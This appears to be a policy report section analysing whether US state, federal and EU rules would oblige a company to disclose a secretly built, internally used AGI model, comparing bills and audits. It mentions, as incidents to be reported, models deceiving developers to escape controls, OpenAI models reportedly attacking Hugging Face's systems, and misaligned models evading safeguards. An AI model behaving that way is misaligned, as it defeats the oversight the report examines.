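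Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, a summary by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The audits could be a real improvement, because neither California nor New York has an independent way to check whether a company's summary is accurate. However, a compliance audit tests whether a company followed the rules, so it would expose a hidden model only if the auditor could examine unreleased systems, and legislators would benefit only if someone gave them the findings. Annual audits are also slow, since a company that finished a model in early 2027 could use it for a year before the first audit began.

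### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice explains in detail how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta declined.

It is unclear how far the EU AI Act applies to a model that a company only uses itself, and no court has ruled on the question. The act's rules for general-purpose models apply when a company places one on the European market. But it also covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and one of its explanatory recitals treats a model as being on the market once its developer has built it into such a system. Kwon and Casper conclude that the act probably covers most internal models that do real work in the EU. Companies can claim an exemption for systems they built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper doubt that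 this would protect a model used to speed up commercial AI development. On their reading, a company would probably have duties under the act if its staff in Dublin used a secret model, but probably not if it kept the model in California.

Even where the act applies, European officials get less information about an internal model than about a released one. Signatories to the code must give the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on a model when they put it on the market, including test results and how they have used the model to develop others. For a model that is only used internally, Kwon and Casper expect the office to receive mainly the company's safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures. Signatories must also report serious incidents throughout a model's life, within two to 15 days depending on the harm.

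The act does require one early warning. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ operations in training. The largest new models would pass that threshold long before training ended. Again, it is uncertain whether the duty covers a model that the company never intends to offer in Europe.

Neither the EU AI Act nor the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires the AI Office to send company reports to the European Parliament. Members can question the Commission, but the act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so it could decline to give details.

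### Why the reports may miss the model

Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses in all these rules. The laws are vague about which internal uses they cover, assessments go out of date, and regulators depend on companies for nearly all their information.

The best example of the vagueness is "extensively," which neither state law defines. A company could argue that 20 researchers using a model for a month does not count as extensive use. A company may also come to use a model internally without ever deciding to deploy it. Researchers try it, give it access to more code, and start relying on it, and there may be no particular day when the experiment became ordinary work.

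Assessments go out of date because a company can change an internal model every day without keeping it stable for customers. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then adjusts daily in February while connecting it to more tools. By March it may be much more capable. If the company judged each change too small to matter, it would not have to disclose anything new until the next quarterly summary. The European code ties new assessments to changes in the model, which is better in principle, but the company still judges whether a change undermines its earlier case for safety.

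Regulators may need information from a company about a system's size or capability to show that they have authority over it, but cannot demand that information until they have shown that authority. Kwon and Casper apply this argument to the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights, but the department would have to know whom to ask. The bill's main penalty is a ban on deployment without approval, and it defines deployment as release outside the company. A firm that kept its model internal could therefore break the bill's other rules for years without facing that penalty.

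This objection is less serious for the companies that matter most. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are known to train frontier models, and an agency with the power to demand documents could ask each of them for a list of its models every month. The agency would have difficulty checking that each list was complete. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work at the plant, and with medicine, where companies must submit trial plans and results before a drug goes on sale.

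### What a useful report would contain

Charnock and colleagues propose questions that a company could answer in a public document or a private report to a regulator. The questions cover what the company's internal models can do, how staff use them, which safeguards apply and who is in charge.

The most useful question in the proposal for a warning about secret AGI is how far the abilities of a company's internal models differ from those of its public ones, including any sudden jump in an area such as hacking. Companies would also report their models' scores on two public tests of programming and AI research, though Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the best models may soon score too highly for the results to mean much. Another question is what share of the computing used to run models goes to internal ones. If that share rose sharply, a regulator would have reason to ask what the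 company was running, even if it had announced nothing.

Charnock and colleagues also ask about control, including whether models typically work without human direction for seconds, hours or days, what proportion of the changes to a company's training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to make a model fool the systems that monitor it. A company that had largely automated its AI research would find it hard to hide this while answering honestly.

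One proposal is for companies to report test scores after every major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. This would fix part of the problem Kwon and Casper describe, but companies would also decide what counts as "major".

The paper acknowledges that disclosure has risks. A competitor that learned how a company divides its computing could infer its research plans, and might speed up its own automated research in response. Details of safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade them. The paper recommends publishing high-level summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or to auditors who have promised confidentiality. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but elected lawmakers would get only the public summary unless a law specifically includes them among the recipients of the details.

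### The bills before Congress

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by early December 2026, but it had several bills to consider. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare the three most comprehensive in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table adds two proposals that are narrower or more drastic.

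| Bill | Main sponsors | Who examines the model | What applies before release | Government power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the company | Tests before internal use, possible limits on capability growth | Block release, order an emergency halt |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | Approval needed to release the model | Refuse approval |
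| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | Disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement | Block dangerous models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Nobody in advance | Very little, since it covers systems offered to others | Order a slowdown or shutdown |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Pause on advanced development | Prohibit the system and punish its developer |

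The SAFE AI Act draft is the only one of the five that would clearly have government testers examine a model before the company's own staff could use it for real work. It would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit how fast a company's models improve or the resources that go into building them, and require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. The centre would need far more staff and money than it has now.

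The draft's main weakness is that most of its duties would not start until 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it unchanged on 3 January 2027, they would start in July 2028, after Altman's March 2028 target for a "true automated AI researcher". The commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but would have no new way of finding out that a dangerous model existed until those duties started.

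Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would license the most advanced models and require approval before their release, which Hashim and colleagues describe as putting the Trump administration's current approach into law. The headline of Schiff's announcement, as distributed by Targeted News Service, promises "guardrails on frontier development", so the bill may also impose duties during development, before release. A licence required only for release would not affect a company that planned to keep its model unreleased.

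The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably since Obernolte and Trahan introduced it with four other House members in July. According to the July summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), that version would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to receive incident reports and license the outside assessors. Reportable incidents would include loss of control and a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, unless the deception happens in a test designed for the purpose. Either would be reportable even if nobody had been hurt.

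The strictest duties in the July version fall on "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years. According to amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a partisan newsletter piece that warns of a shortage of assessors, these developers would need continuous outside assessment, covering models they use internally. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a forum post on the July text, objects that an earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and special pay for technical experts, while the July bill does little more than define the under secretary's job. Without a budget, the under secretary would struggle to read the reports or question them.

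Trahan's revision would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Because those requirements concern research inside the company, they would cover some hidden models regardless of the company's plans for them. The bill remains the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally backed the new version.

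Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill's main requirement is that companies be able to shut down, slow or suspend their most powerful systems, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would also have to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

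The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it applies only to systems that a company offers to others, that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and that earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had never released. A lawyer could argue that the incident stopped being a test once the agents reached Hugging Face's real systems, but the bill still would not have covered an unreleased model.

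Sanders and Casar would go furthest, with a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until the new department has set safeguards, according to Kyler (2026), *Legislation to control AI is promising, but we need the whole world*, a newspaper column by an environmental campaigner. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* adds that Sanders has proposed 20 years in prison for anyone who develops superintelligence. Such a ban would give insiders a crime to report, which they now lack, so existing whistleblower and trade-secret protections would apply much more clearly. But a company that had already built a forbidden system would have a much stronger reason to hide it.

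Several smaller proposals deal more directly with information. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill of 25 June that would make frontier developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. This duty would suit hidden models well, because a company would have to report what its model could do before anything had gone wrong. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which the Office of Rep. Whitesides promotes, would direct the Commerce Department's testing centre to track how well AI systems do AI research without human help. The centre would need the companies' internal figures to do this properly.

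CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes Anthropic's own draft bill. Under it, independent evaluators would periodically examine a company's frontier models and have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department if they found an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Commerce could then ask a federal judge to halt the model. No other part of the government could suspend the model's development or internal use.

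The 72-hour rule would be slower than SB 53's 24-hour deadline for life-threatening incidents, but it would require evaluators to report imminent dangers without waiting for an incident. It would not require them to report a safe model, however capable. The draft would also override some state laws, including California's, so it could end the only regular report on internal use that large American developers currently have to file. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

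### The White House accord

The federal government currently relies on voluntary commitments. In late September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. NPR reports that they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

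A company that missed the deadline would not break any law. Even if it met the deadline, it could decide much of what its auditor saw, and the auditor would ordinarily report to the company paying it. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators, on uneven terms they negotiated during the autumn. Developers that did not sign, such as Safe Superintelligence, have made no commitment.

Congress may still be able to use the accord in January. Committee chairs could ask each signatory to name its auditor, list the models the auditor may examine, and say whether the contract allows the auditor to talk to lawmakers. A company that had hired an auditor only for its products would have to admit that nobody independent was checking its other models.

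### If a company had AGI and kept it

Suppose a large Californian developer finishes a model on 1 March 2027. The company's own tests suggest that it outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which is OpenAI's definition of AGI. The company gives the model to its researchers, does not plan to sell it and has no accidents.

No existing law would require a company that had secretly built AGI to tell Congress, or to use the word AGI with anyone. Existing disclosure duties depend on computing power, revenue, risk and incidents, so the company could not avoid them by disputing the definition of AGI, but it could meet them without revealing that it had built AGI.

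The European Commission might be the first to receive notice, since the company would have had to notify it before finishing training if the EU's threshold applied. If the company planned to keep the model out of Europe entirely, it would probably tell the Commission nothing. California's Office of Emergency Services would normally receive a confidential summary by about 1 June if the company used the model extensively enough to prompt a risk assessment. In that summary, the company might state that a new research model posed an acceptable risk. New York's office would receive something similar if the company used the model there. An Illinois auditor might examine the model in 2028, and an auditor under the White House accord would learn about it only if the company's contract allowed.

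An accident would lead to earlier disclosure. If the model deceived the company to escape its controls in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely, the company would have to report it within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. But the company would first have to notice the deception, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

A startup with no revenue would have even fewer duties. It would still have to report incidents in California if its model was large enough, but only companies above the revenue threshold have to submit quarterly summaries. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an essay on the June draft that became the FRONTIER Act, describes the same gap in that draft's main duties and names Safe Superintelligence as the company that might be exempt. A threshold based only on computing or research spending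 would avoid this gap, since a company has to pay for chips even if it hides its model from customers.

The answer would change considerably if the bills were in force:

- Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test the model before researchers could use it. Commerce would know by 1 March at the latest.
- The MONITOR Act's licence would come into play only if the company decided to release the model.
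- Under the revised FRONTIER Act, the company would have to disclose and submit to audits of any recursive self-improvement, and if it were very large, an outside assessor would probably be examining its internal models already.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would require no notice to anyone, because the company was not offering the model to others and had earned nothing from it.
- Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the answer would depend on how the final text defined superintelligence. A model that only matched people might be legal to possess, but the pause on advanced development would probably have forbidden the company to train it.

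Even under the SAFE AI Act, companies would report unreleased models to the executive branch. The commerce secretary would decide whether to tell Congress, much as Stimson decided which members of Congress to tell about the atomic bomb. The House members who wrote to the White House in May wanted prompt briefings on sudden advances. American intelligence law already requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. An AI bill could similarly require the Commerce Department to notify the leaders of named committees within a set number of days after a company reports an internal model above a certain level of ability.

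Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed giving Congress a more direct role. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her proposal as a framework, not yet a bill. The framework would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress and renew it every ten years. Executives would sign safety and compliance certifications each quarter under penalty of perjury. If those certifications had to list every model in internal use, an executive who left one out could go to prison. Congress would also have to vote on whether each large AI company could operate, and the companies would lobby hard over each vote.
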